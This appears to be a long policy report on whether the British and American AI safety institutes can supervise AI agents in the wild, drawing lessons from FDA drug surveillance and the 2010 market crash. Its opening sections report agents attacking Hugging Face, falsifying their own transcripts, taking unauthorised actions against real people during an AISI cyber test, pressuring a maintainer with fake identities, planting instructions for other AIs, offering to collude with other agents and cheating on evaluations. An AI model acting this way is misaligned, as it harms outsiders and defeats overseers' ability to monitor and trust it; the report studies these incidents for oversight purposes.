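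These AI analysts made errors that the team did not catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and one failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly deceptive. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that its analysts had lied. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified parts of their own record in about 7 per cent of them, though METR found only small tests of the technique.

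Several questions stayed open:

- METR could not say what share of all the agents joined in, because OpenAI withheld the exact total. If it was 20,000, about 6 per cent used the message store. If it was 90,000, about 1.3 per cent did.
- OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, so the team could not rerun it to test an explanation.
- OpenAI had wiped an earlier message store on 6 July, and METR saw only one transcript from before that date.
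- Agents had gained administrator access to the shared system by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages in between, but could not exclude it.
- The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and repairs worked.

OpenAI set the dates and agreed on the questions with METR in advance. It could also remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but acknowledged that some drafting decisions were affected by its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, argued that investigators should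 have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has to American transport accidents, and that the law should require it if companies refuse. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

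Even with these restrictions, METR had an easier job than a supervisor of many firms would, because one company held nearly all the records and wanted the investigation. METR could check the company's account against Hugging Face's on one point, the date the agents lost access to the company's systems, and the two agreed.

### AISI's own incident

Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, AISI found that agents in one of its own tests had also acted against outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which seven models tried, over 122 runs, to break into simulated networks. To measure the models' full ability, AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents access to the internet.

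In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the person in charge to accept it, but that person refused. Agents also sent harmful files to strangers, planted instructions for other AI systems to find, and left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but concluded that in several cases human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, had prevented it.

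The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's security team noticed them on the morning of 28 July, when its general monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The alarm depended on one agent's choice of route, and an ordinary connection might not have set it off. AISI acknowledged that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation while it ran, and that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

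AISI had seen earlier signs that agents might not keep to their tasks. A week before the alarm, it had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Its staff had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models, and AISI concluded that they should have revisited that decision sooner. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules, but some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

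Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in 1 of its 35 (3 per cent). These percentages are not reliable failure rates, because the runs were not independent. Later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left online. AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected clusters, most of them from a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. An evaluator who treated the runs as separate trials would be too confident in the rates.

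Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported that some commentators had wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to promote the developers' products. That suspicion is hard to apply to AISI's own case, because AISI has no model to sell. The conditions were unusual, though, and AISI does not know how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere or when the agent understood that its actions were real.

AISI said it would restrict internet access in its cyber exercises, check that each task has a legitimate solution, and monitor evaluations live so that it could block actions as they happened. It also began to audit past tests for similar behaviour and planned an independent review by METR. On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reported that Ollie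 Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, had also pressed for live oversight, saying that detection after an incident would not be enough.

### Which skills carried over

METR's inquiry relied mostly on skills evaluators already had, such as reading an agent's transcript, recognising how an impossible task encourages cheating, and testing an automated classifier against examples. The team also had to do forensic work, such as dating each action, measuring what was missing from the record and checking whether an agent had tampered with it. Evaluators rarely need to do this for tests they design themselves, because they decide in advance what the software will save. The team also relied on OpenAI for data, computing power and the time of nine researchers, who explained the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the datasets.

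AISI's staff were similarly well prepared to explain what had happened. They searched all 122 runs with software and then had experts read the suspicious passages, much as they do in ordinary evaluations. They were less prepared to notice it. The security team raised the alarm, and AISI also relied on outsiders, including the person who rejected the code and GitHub, which helped AISI remove what the agent had left behind and notify the people the agent had contacted. AISI had to add live monitoring, a skill that a supervisor would use every day.

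AISI then returned to testing single models. In September it published a simulated test in which GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. The test will help developers and ministers, but it would not detect agents reusing one another's accounts.

The tool study used fewer of the institute's existing skills. AISI already used language models to classify answers, and the blind check by human experts follows the same logic as a good evaluation. The study took its catalogue of tasks from the Department of Labor, its tool categories from CAISI, its tree method from Anthropic, and the regulators' concerns about payments from the Bank of England. Topic modelling and trend regression are standard methods in the social sciences, so a small team could use them without new legal powers.

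The same team could not have gone much further with public data. Stein proposes that follow-up work in finance measure agents' share of all transactions, how concentrated they are in particular markets or periods, how correlated their actions are, and early signs of stress in payment systems. All of these require records that banks and payment companies hold, which a public catalogue of tools does not include.

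## Which of the needed skills do the institutes have, and can they get the rest?

The institutes' staff are mostly specialists in machine learning, computer security and the natural sciences, which prepares them to explain why an agent misbehaved. Estimating how agents affect prices, or how far a failure would spread between firms, takes skills that evaluators practise less. The institutes could hire people with these skills, borrow them from other public bodies, pay outside researchers or use AI tools for some of the analysis. But neither institute was advertising research posts in autumn 2026.

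### Whom the institutes employ

AISI reported more than 100 technical staff in November 2026. Its total staff must be larger, because it also has policy, operations and strategy teams, according to AISI's *About*. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the whole institute at roughly 100 employees, but that figure probably covers only the technical staff.

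Job advertisements give the best picture of what the institutes' staff know. AISI describes its chemical and biological team as a mix of machine-learning researchers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists and policy specialists. Its Model Transparency team studies whether models recognise and game their tests, and recruits people with experience in evaluations or in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The Human Influence team draws on cognitive science and computational social science, which uses software and large datasets to study how people behave.

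Two other teams come closer to a supervisor's work. In April 2025, AISI sought people to track the use of AI and advise policymakers on emerging risks (*Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*). In June 2026, its Societal Impacts team was recruiting engineers. AISI's *Research Engineer* lists collecting and analysing publicly available agents as a possible project, much as Stein had done with agent tools. Applicants needed experience of writing Python code, while economics was helpful but not required, as were criminology and security studies.

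In the United States, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists software engineers, AI researchers, cybersecurity and biosecurity experts, and measurement scientists among the centre's staff. One of its six teams, Applied Systems, measures AI after deployment. It runs field tests to learn which systems people prefer, studies how much AI raises their productivity, and checks whether benchmarks are statistically valid. These skills are useful for a supervisor, but the team's listed projects concern people using AI systems, and none is described as involving different firms' agents dealing with one another.

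The American government has also published the posts it wants to add. In its budget request for 2027, NIST asked for 34 more at CAISI, with these titles grouped by type:

| Type of post | Number |
|---|---|
| AI research and engineering | 11 |
| Computer science and IT | 6 |
| AI evaluation | 5 |
| Management, analysis and administration | 5 |
| Cyber offence | 2 |
| Data science | 2 |
| Physical science | 2 |
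| AI standards | 1 |

None of the 34 positions is for an economist, a statistician or a network scientist. The two data scientists might have some of that training, and CAISI may not hire exactly the people described in the budget request. But NIST wants $11 million of the extra $16 million for rapid testing and the other $5 million for research and published evaluations of frontier models, which would make CAISI a larger evaluation institute.

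The request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed $100 million in 2026 but, according to FedScoop, withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. AISI already has £66 million a year, and in October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for it, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the government spread that over three years, AISI's annual budget would rise by about 60 per cent.

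Article 70 of the EU's AI Act requires each national authority that supervises AI to have enough permanently available staff who understand AI technologies, data and computing, personal data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks, and who know the relevant standards and legal requirements. The institutes' published job descriptions match the technical requirements well but show much less sign of expertise in data protection, fundamental rights or law. Evaluators rarely need that expertise because they don't handle customers' records or decide whether a firm broke a rule.

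Article 70 does not mention economics, network analysis or survey design. An authority could meet all its requirements and still be unable to work out how many hospitals depend on one model, or whether pricing agents had raised grocery prices. The expertise it requires suits inspecting one product at a time, which is most of what the Act requires national authorities to do.

### Which skills evaluation teaches

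The ratings below are inferences from the work evaluators do, since a good evaluator might also have learned economics elsewhere.

| Skill | Does evaluation work train it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reading agents' transcripts | Yes | Evaluators read them to see whether an agent solved a task, cheated or gave up |
| Designing experiments | Yes | They set the conditions, repeat the runs and compare the results |
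| Knowing how models fail | Yes | They try to provoke failures all day |
| Building simulations | Partly | They build simulated networks and websites, but a simulated market also needs realistic buyers and sellers |
| Spotting abnormal activity | Partly | They know how to measure a detector's errors, but not what normal business looks like |
| Reconstructing events | Partly | They can follow one agent through a complete record, but firms' logs are incomplete and don't match |
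| Designing surveys | Partly | Studies with volunteers teach them to word questions, but not to sample firms or deal with refusals |
| Estimating effects from observational data | Partly | They know statistics, but they usually control who gets the treatment |
| Modelling networks of firms | No | They rarely need to find out which firm depends on which |
| Producing evidence for enforcement | No | Companies cooperate voluntarily, and the institutes cannot penalise them |

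Transcript reading transfers most directly to supervising agents. The American think tank IFP says that evaluators read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check whether it found a real solution, and whether a failure came from a bad question. An investigator would read a shopping agent's log in the same way to learn why it paid twice. AISI also has strong experience with experiments. Its Human Influence team runs randomised trials, in which researchers randomly assign volunteers to talk to different AI systems, so any later difference between the groups is probably due to the system.

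Supervisors have to work without random assignment. Suppose an analyst compares 100 shops that use sales agents with 100 that don't, and finds that 4 per cent of customers complain in the average shop with an agent and 2 per cent in the average shop without. In a randomised trial, that would suggest that agents double complaints. But suppose 75 of the shops with agents are large, compared with 25 of those without, and that 5 per cent of customers complain in large shops and 1 per cent in small ones, whether or not the shop uses an agent. The averages would still be 4 and 2 per cent, although the agents had no effect. Correcting for size is easy once the analyst thinks of it. Economists who study markets learn which differences of this kind to expect and how to look for the ones nobody recorded.

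Network modelling poses a similar problem. AISI staff already draw arrow diagrams of a model's abilities, but they choose the arrows themselves, whereas a network scientist has to discover them and misses some. If a search finds 80 per cent of the supply links between firms, it finds both links in a two-step chain 64 per cent of the time and all three in a three-step chain about half the time. The map would look nearly complete but leave out much of the indirect dependence that a supervisor most needs to find.

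Survey designers also spend much of their effort on missing answers. A model always produces some reply to an evaluator's question, but a firm may ignore a letter. If an institute asked 1,000 shops whether they used agents, 300 replied and 180 of those said yes, the share among those that replied would be 60 per cent. The share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 18 per cent, if none of the other shops used agents, to 88 per cent, if all of them did. A survey designer would narrow that range by telephoning a random sample of the shops that hadn't replied.

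Gathering evidence fit for enforcement is the needed skill furthest from what the institutes do now. When evaluators find a weakness, they usually tell the developer, who fixes it, and neither side has a reason to argue about the proof. A shop facing a fine would dispute who had access to the logs, whether anyone altered them, and whether a rate measured in simulation applied to its own agent on the day in question. Evaluators would need lawyers and investigators to teach them how to gather evidence that withstands these challenges. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that when a peer asked in 2025 whether AISI might get binding regulatory functions, the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, described the institute as committed to scientific research.

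### Hiring

Government pay is far below what AI companies offer. Most AISI technical staff earn between £65,000 and £145,000, and The New York Times found that many had given up packages worth millions to work there. AISI reaches even these salaries by adding a technical allowance to ordinary civil service pay. At the top of the scale, the allowance nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605. CAISI would offer its new researchers $143,913 or $169,279 a year. IFP thinks CAISI needs to pay around $195,200 on average, and more for senior researchers and team leaders.

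Pay may be less of an obstacle to hiring for the missing skills, because AI companies compete hardest for machine-learning researchers. Survey statisticians and competition economists have other employers, many of them in the public sector. But the allowance could create unequal pay at the same level. AISI justifies it by the need for deep technical expertise in frontier AI, so an economist without that expertise might receive only the base salary of £61,620 while a colleague at the same level earned £105,000 or more.

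AISI could still afford a modest team in London. Twenty people paid in the middle of that level would cost about £2.6 million a year in pay and pension contributions, or 4 per cent of its budget. Even if offices and equipment doubled the cost, it would stay under 8 per cent. In Washington, IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so 20 would cost $7 million, most of CAISI's current $10 million.

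Money does not guarantee recruitment. On 23 November 2026, a month after the extra £120 million was announced, AISI's *Careers* listed no open technical research roles and named the institute's chief scientist and a research director as former staff. The new money may not have reached the hiring managers. AISI's parent department was also being broken up. Computer Weekly reported in July that Lord Tarassenko had told the House of Lords a new organisation would take 12 months to get going, and had asked whether AISI could keep up its momentum.

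Conditions in the United States look worse. None of CAISI's six teams was hiring at the end of September 2026. Its jobs are open only to US citizens, whereas AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical work. AP reported that a director appointed in April lost the job within days and that the next one resigned after a few months. An economist with a secure post at another agency would have little reason to move to CAISI.

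### Secondments and joint teams

That economist might agree to a secondment, in which an employee works for another organisation for a fixed time and then returns. AISI already takes staff this way, and it says the agreement that the British and American institutes signed in April 2024 provided for exchanges of experts. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority and Financial Conduct Authority both employ economists and data specialists who work with company records, so an institute could borrow people who already do this work on other subjects.

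Members of a joint team could also learn from each other. A competition economist would learn that an agent may behave differently after an overnight update, and an evaluator would learn how a retailer sets prices. The study of agent tools by AISI and the Bank of England is a small precedent. AISI supplied the method and the Bank supplied the question.

IFP lists staff loans from other American agencies among the stopgaps open to CAISI, but calls them piecemeal and insufficient even for a minimal version of the centre. That is a fair judgement if CAISI needs 30 or 40 evaluators, because no other agency could spare that many. A supervisory team might need only a few economists and survey designers, so the shortage of staff to borrow would affect it less.

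Under the American secondment arrangement that IFP has in mind, the home agency receives no reimbursement, so it loses an analyst while still paying the salary. An analyst who needs three months to learn how AI agents work spends a quarter of a one-year secondment on training, but only a twelfth of a three-year one. Confidentiality rules may also stop analysts from bringing the payment or sales records that made their work possible at the home agency.

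The institutes can also lose staff to loans. In October 2026 the Trump administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites a report by The Information. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, became its vice-chair in September, as the title of the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) indicates, and also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Governments short of AI experts tend to move them closer to their leaders, and a joint team on agents would have to compete for the same people.

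### Paying outside researchers

Both institutes already buy in a good deal of expertise. Under its proposed expansion, CAISI would spend $5.1 million in the first year on pay and benefits for new staff, and almost exactly the same amount on research contracts and services from outside government. CAISI has also invited experts to work as guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

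AISI's grants have gone mostly to subjects other than agent ecosystems. By February 2026, its Alignment Project, which studies how to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, had received £27 million from AISI and its partners and was funding 60 projects. The 20 grants for systemic safety, the subject closest to agent ecosystems, were together worth at most £4 million. AISI could change what it asks applicants to study, and so commission more work on ecosystems without hiring anyone.

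Contracts work well for studies with a clear end, such as designing a survey of deployers or finding out whether an outage at one developer changed prices. They work poorly for daily monitoring, which must continue after a two-year grant runs out. Outside researchers also need data, and a firm that reluctantly gives its logs to a government may refuse to let a university see them.

Contractors may also have conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining the institute. An institute can require contractors to sell such stakes too, but the economists who know most about retail pricing may have retailers as clients. The institutes would need at least one or two experts of their own anyway, to catch contractors' mistakes, such as comparing large shops with small ones.

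### Letting AI tools do the analysis

AI tools could reduce the number of people a supervisor needs, because they can read far more records than any team. Evaluators already use them. METR used agents to analyse most of the material on the Hugging Face attack, but the agents made errors that the team caught late.

Counting cases is the riskiest use of a log-reading tool. Suppose a tool reads 100,000 agents' logs, looking for payments made without permission, and flags 3,000. If it catches 80 per cent of the real cases and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the normal logs, about 1,300 of the 100,000 logs contain a real case, and nearly 2,000 of the flags are false. An analyst who used the number of flags as the count would report more than twice the true number.

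People can detect this by reading a random sample of logs themselves. At ten minutes a log, one person would need 125 hours, a little over three working weeks, to read 750 logs, which would contain about ten real cases. That would put the true rate between 0.6 and 2.4 per cent, enough to show that the tool's 3 per cent is too high. People have to repeat the reading whenever the tool or the agents change, so the tool saves less staff time than it first appears to. The readers also need to be able to recognise an unauthorised payment, which takes some knowledge of how the businesses work.

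Tools are safer for finding cases that people then check, or for writing code that matches one firm's records with another's, than for answering causal questions, where their errors are hardest to see. A tool can compare the 200 shops in seconds, but if nobody tells it to consider their size, it may return the wrong answer with a convincing chart. An experienced economist would gain a lot from such a tool, but a team without that expertise would have no good way to tell which results to believe.

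### What evaluation would lose

An institute could also retrain the evaluators it has. NIST expects the 34 new posts at CAISI to raise the number of published evaluation reports from four to eight in 2027, and from five to twelve a year by 2029, which is one extra report for every five to nine posts. At that rate, moving ten people to work on agent ecosystems would mean one or two fewer reports a year, if CAISI resumed publishing. The loss could be larger, because the people best suited to the new work would be those who know most about how agents fail.

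IFP expects the demand for evaluators to ease. It argues that building tests takes most of the engineering effort, and that finished tests can run for many years without major updates, freeing staff for other priorities. But in 2026, precautions that had seemed adequate for AISI's tests of weaker models failed with newer ones. The institutes have to rebuild tests of agents as the agents improve, and they now also have to watch the tests while they run.

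Demand is also growing in other ways. In late 2026 the Prime Minister offered AISI's evaluations to AI companies and its expertise to other countries, and promised details of new international standards from the institute, according to 10 Downing Street. With those commitments and no open research posts, AISI could not spare many evaluators. It could lend a few part-time to explain model failures to newly hired or seconded economists. This would use the skill that is hardest to find elsewhere and leave most of the testing staff in place.

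## How did drug and financial regulators learn to watch products and markets in use?

Some staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) use trial results to judge drugs before approval, while others study the drugs' effects once the public is taking them. For years the second group had much less influence, and Congress acted only after a scandal over a painkiller in 2004. Financial regulators supervised the firms in the market but could not quickly combine those firms' records, as they found when share prices collapsed for a few minutes in May 2010.

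### Trial reviewers and epidemiologists

Before a company can sell a new drug, it must show the FDA that the drug is safe and effective, mainly through randomised trials. Trials are good at showing whether a drug causes an effect, but they are small. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of 3,000 trial patients had could harm up to 10,000 people among ten million users. Trial patients are also carefully selected, while the public includes people who take the drug for years or alongside other drugs.

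After a drug is approved, companies must send the FDA reports of harm, and doctors and patients may do so. The reports alone are hard to interpret, because 40 cases of liver failure would be a much higher rate among 100,000 users than among ten million. Epidemiologists, who study illness in whole populations, estimate how many people took the drug, calculate the rate of harm and compare it with the rate in people who did not take it. Because patients are not randomly assigned to drugs, epidemiologists also have to account for the possibility that sicker patients get different ones.

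The two kinds of specialist worked in separate offices. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared them in *Drug Safety* (2006).

| | Office of New Drugs | Office of Drug Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, 2005 | 715 | 106 |
| Spending, 2005 | $110.6 million | $26.9 million |
| Part of spending paid by drug companies' fees | $57.2 million | $7.6 million |
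| Main evidence | Clinical trials | Reports of harm and health records |
| Deadlines | Set by agreement with industry | None of that kind |
| Power to act on a drug already on sale | Yes | No, it advised the Office of New Drugs |

The fees partly explain the imbalance. From 1992 companies paid the FDA to speed up its reviews, and until 2002 the agency could not spend that money on watching drugs after approval. It also had to report to Congress each year on whether it had met its review deadlines, but it had no such targets for safety monitoring. Still, the FDA estimated that staff in the Office of New Drugs spent about half their time on safety, before and after approval.

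### Vioxx

In 1999, the drug company Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis. A trial the following year found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Vioxx might have been causing heart attacks, or naproxen might have been preventing them. The FDA added the finding to the drug's label in 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial comparing it with a placebo found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes in patients who took it for more than 18 months.

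At a Senate hearing that November, David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, accused the agency of failing to protect the public. He had led a study of about 1.4 million patients' health records, and he and his co-authors later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. According to GAO, critics alleged that the FDA had been slow to act on evidence it obtained in 2001, and supervisors had reportedly discouraged scientists from questioning the safety of certain drugs.

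One trial gave the first warning about the drug and another ended its sale, so epidemiology did not catch something trials had missed. The case exposed the weak position of the people whose job was to follow up such warnings. They could analyse health records and write a recommendation, but a different office decided what to do with it.

### What the 2006 inquiries found

GAO examined how the FDA had handled four other drugs, including Bextra, a painkiller that could cause severe skin reactions. In March 2004 the safety staff recommended the FDA's strongest label warning after finding that the reactions were 8 to 13 times as common as with similar drugs. The Office of New Drugs did not agree until about five months later, after asking for another comparison. In 2005 a joint meeting of outside advisers recommended keeping Bextra on sale, but a few months later the FDA asked the maker to withdraw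 it.

GAO attributed such delays partly to the lack of agreed criteria for when a risk justified a warning or a withdrawal, so decisions depended on the judgement of whoever was reviewing the data. The safety office did not track its own recommendations or their outcomes, and it had eight directors in ten years, four of them temporary. Its main surveillance division, with a staff of 47, wrote about 600 analyses in 2004. The Office of New Drugs requested 71 per cent of these, and the division itself initiated only 7 per cent. GAO chose its four cases because each had a serious safety problem, so they cannot show how often the process worked smoothly. Several FDA staff said that the offices agreed most of the time.

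The FDA had also commissioned a study from the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the US government on health. *Drug Safety Reform*, in the trade publication In Vivo, reported that the agency wanted to ease pressure from Congress to split safety work from the review of new drugs. The study committee spoke in confidence with more than 30 FDA staff, and the Institute of Medicine's *A Culture of Safety* (2007) described an organisation "in urgent need of great change".

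The committee traced much of the friction to differences in training. Most reviewers of new drugs were physicians used to randomised trials, and they often regarded data from health records as "soft". The safety staff gave the same data great weight, but they knew less about trials and seldom had to consider a drug's benefits. Each side thought the other's understanding was incomplete. Managers told the committee that the safety office could not do more because its staff lacked sophistication and experience, but the office had so little money and changed directors so often that it would have struggled to acquire either.

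### Why the FDA kept both offices

Consumer groups, several medical researchers and Senator Charles Grassley wanted a separate drug safety centre. They argued that the officials who had approved a drug should not be the only ones to decide whether the approval had been a mistake. A reviewer who has spent a year concluding that a drug is safe has a motive to doubt evidence that it is unsafe.

The Institute of Medicine took that argument seriously but recommended against a split. Reviewers learn a great deal about a drug by following its trials for years, and a separate body would lose that knowledge. Staff who looked only at harm might also restrict drugs whose benefits outweighed their risks. For a patient with no other treatment, a drug that causes one serious reaction in 1,000 people may be worth taking. The committee proposed that a member of the safety office join the review team for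 every new drug, and that the two offices hold joint authority over safety decisions after approval. The study's summary, *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), also called for more epidemiologists and better access to large databases of health records.

This was a judgement about people and incentives, and the committee had no trial of a separate centre to compare with. It did not rule one out, and said that if its reforms failed to restore trust, the government might have no alternative but to reorganise the agency. There was some reason to doubt that this would help, because officials had already reorganised the safety office four times in ten years without improving its position.

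Change was slow at first. Managed Healthcare Executive reported that the FDA planned to give the surveillance office a clear role in approvals and put a senior safety manager in each review office. According to Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Safety Reforms Not Enough To Fix Problems, IoM Committee Says*, GAO rejected lack of money as the reason for the delay in handing over more responsibility and wanted the FDA to have a deadline.

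Congress then strengthened the FDA's powers through the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of September 2007. Until then, the agency could rarely require a company to study a drug already on sale, and it had to negotiate changes to warning labels. The Act let it order such studies, require safety-related label changes and impose plans for managing a drug's risks. The Act also authorised more money for safety work and required the FDA to build a system that would actively look for harm in the records of 100 million people.

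### Sentinel

The FDA built that system, called Sentinel, mostly from the bills that American health insurers receive. A bill shows which drug a pharmacy supplied or which illness a hospital treated. The insurers convert their records to a common format and keep them on their own computers. When the FDA has a question, Sentinel's operations centre sends each insurer the same program. The insurers run it and return only totals, which the centre combines.

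Suppose three insurers find 12 cases of internal bleeding among 20,000 users of a new drug, 9 among 15,000 and 9 among another 15,000. The combined rate is 30 cases in 50,000 users, or 6 per 10,000. If the rate for an older drug is 3 per 10,000, the new one may be causing harm. The insurers can share these counts without handing over any patient's file. A real study would also adjust for differences in the patients' age and health.

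FDA did not announce Sentinel's full-scale operation until 2016, nine years after the Act. By October 2025, according to the Sentinel Initiative, the system held 541.5 million patient identifiers, more than the US population because people who change insurer can be counted twice. Insurers were adding new data on 138.7 million people.

Before the FDA orders a company to study a drug after approval, it must decide whether Sentinel could answer the question instead. By the end of 2024, the FDA had judged Sentinel good enough to assess 26 serious risks of 11 drugs and had finished assessing 16 of those risks, according to Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025).

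The same assessment lists 86 studies over three years, which contributed to one product withdrawal, four label changes and five reviews of applications to sell drugs. In 17 studies the FDA concluded that it did not need to act. One label change began when a medical journal reported that an infant given a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, had developed dangerously low blood sugar. The FDA used Sentinel to find out how often children took these drugs and how often this happened, and then approved a warning.

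Sentinel also helped the FDA remove rules that it no longer thought necessary. Since 2015, patients taking clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, had needed regular blood tests under a special programme. The FDA ended the programme in June 2025, after evidence that included studies of insurance and medical records.

Sentinel has been less useful for finding harms that nobody suspects. Since 2022 the FDA has routinely scanned it for unexpected patterns in new drugs. By the end of 2024 two scans had raised alerts, which the FDA investigated and closed without further evaluation. The drugs may have been safe, since most scans matched the trial results. But most of Sentinel's known effect on decisions has come from testing existing suspicions. Insurance bills leave out clinical detail, so the FDA has started to add hospitals' electronic records. Sentinel's operations centre wrote the assessment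 with the FDA, and an outside auditor might judge the system's influence differently.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Financial regulators had to explain a market crash that lasted minutes. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down on the day, fell by several per cent more in a few minutes and then recovered most of the loss. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below what the securities had been worth moments earlier, and some shares sold for a cent.

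The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, published their joint account on 30 September, nearly five months later. According to that account, an investment fund had set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at a target rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

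Fast trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. At 10,000 contracts a minute it would try to sell 900, and at 20,000 it would try to sell 1,800, even if the extra trades were only the same contracts changing hands. In one 14-second period, the fast traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more. Prices began to recover after the exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The fund's program had done what its owner asked, and a test in an ordinary market might have found nothing wrong.

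The futures side was easier to reconstruct because one exchange in Chicago had records of every E-mini trade and the account behind it. Shares traded on about a dozen exchanges and many private venues, each with its own records, so the SEC had no single source that showed an order's path from the customer to the final sale.

The economist Andrei Kirilenko, then at the CFTC, and three co-authors used the exchange's records to study how each type of trader behaved. The *Journal of Finance* published their paper in 2017. The researchers sorted 15,422 accounts by how much each traded and whether it tended to end up with more or fewer contracts, and classed only 16 as high-frequency traders. They compared 6 May with the three days before it and found that these 16 traders did not change their behaviour when prices fell. The 16 had never been willing to hold more than a few thousand contracts,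 far fewer than the fund was selling.

Because the fast traders behaved as usual during the crash, the danger lay in how ordinary strategies combined with one very large order. Had they behaved unusually, officials could have looked for the faulty firm. Price records alone could not have distinguished these explanations. Officials also needed account data and economists who knew which groups to compare.

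Even this reconstruction was incomplete. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the 2010 account had not identified, with contributing to the crash by spoofing. Kirilenko's study used records of completed trades, which omit a spoofer's large orders because he cancels them. Economists still disagree about how much Sarao's orders contributed to the crash.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

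In July 2012 the SEC required the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build the single record of trading that the SEC had lacked. The Consolidated Audit Trail would track every order for American shares and share options from the customer's broker through any change, cancellation or trade. Firms would synchronise their clocks and report in the same format.

The exchanges and FINRA had to write the plan together and share the cost, and the SEC did not approve it until November 2016. Their first contractor missed the deadline a year later, and they replaced it in 2019 with a FINRA subsidiary. Brokers started reporting in June 2020, ten years after the crash. The SEC estimated in 2016 that the whole industry would spend $2.4 billion to set up the system and $1.7 billion a year to comply. By the mid-2020s, the central database alone cost around $250 million a year to run.

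Throughout the project, brokers and some politicians have objected to a government database of ordinary investors' trades, and firms have disputed who should pay for it. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth, and in July a federal appeals court struck down the system's funding arrangement. The system was still running at the end of 2025, while the SEC reviewed its scope and cost.

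SEC staff used the audit trail to count how many accounts traded GameStop shares each day when small investors drove up the price in January 2021. Their report still took about nine months, because analysis and official approval take time even when the records are in one place. The audit trail also leaves out futures, so it would not contain the E-mini orders that set off the 2010 crash. Analyzing the two markets together would still require the SEC and the CFTC to combine their data.

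### The Office of Financial Research

The banking crisis of 2008 showed regulators that they could not see how firms depended on one another. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, other firms struggled to work out how much its many subsidiaries owed them. In 2010 Congress created the Office of Financial Research (OFR) within the Treasury to collect data and study risks to the whole financial system. Fees on large financial companies pay for the office, and it can demand data by subpoena. It supports a council of regulators, who are responsible for taking any action.

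The OFR helped promote a worldwide 20-character code that identifies each legal entity in a financial contract. Without a common code, the same bank can appear under several names, which makes it impossible to map the links between firms accurately. The office also published research on how failures spread. In a 2013 working paper for the OFR, Paul Glasserman and Peyton Young found that direct losses passed from bank to bank add little to the damage, unless banks differ greatly in size and lend heavily to one another, or something else magnifies the shock, such as forced sales of assets. A map of who owes whom can therefore make contagion look more dangerous than it is, or miss its main cause.

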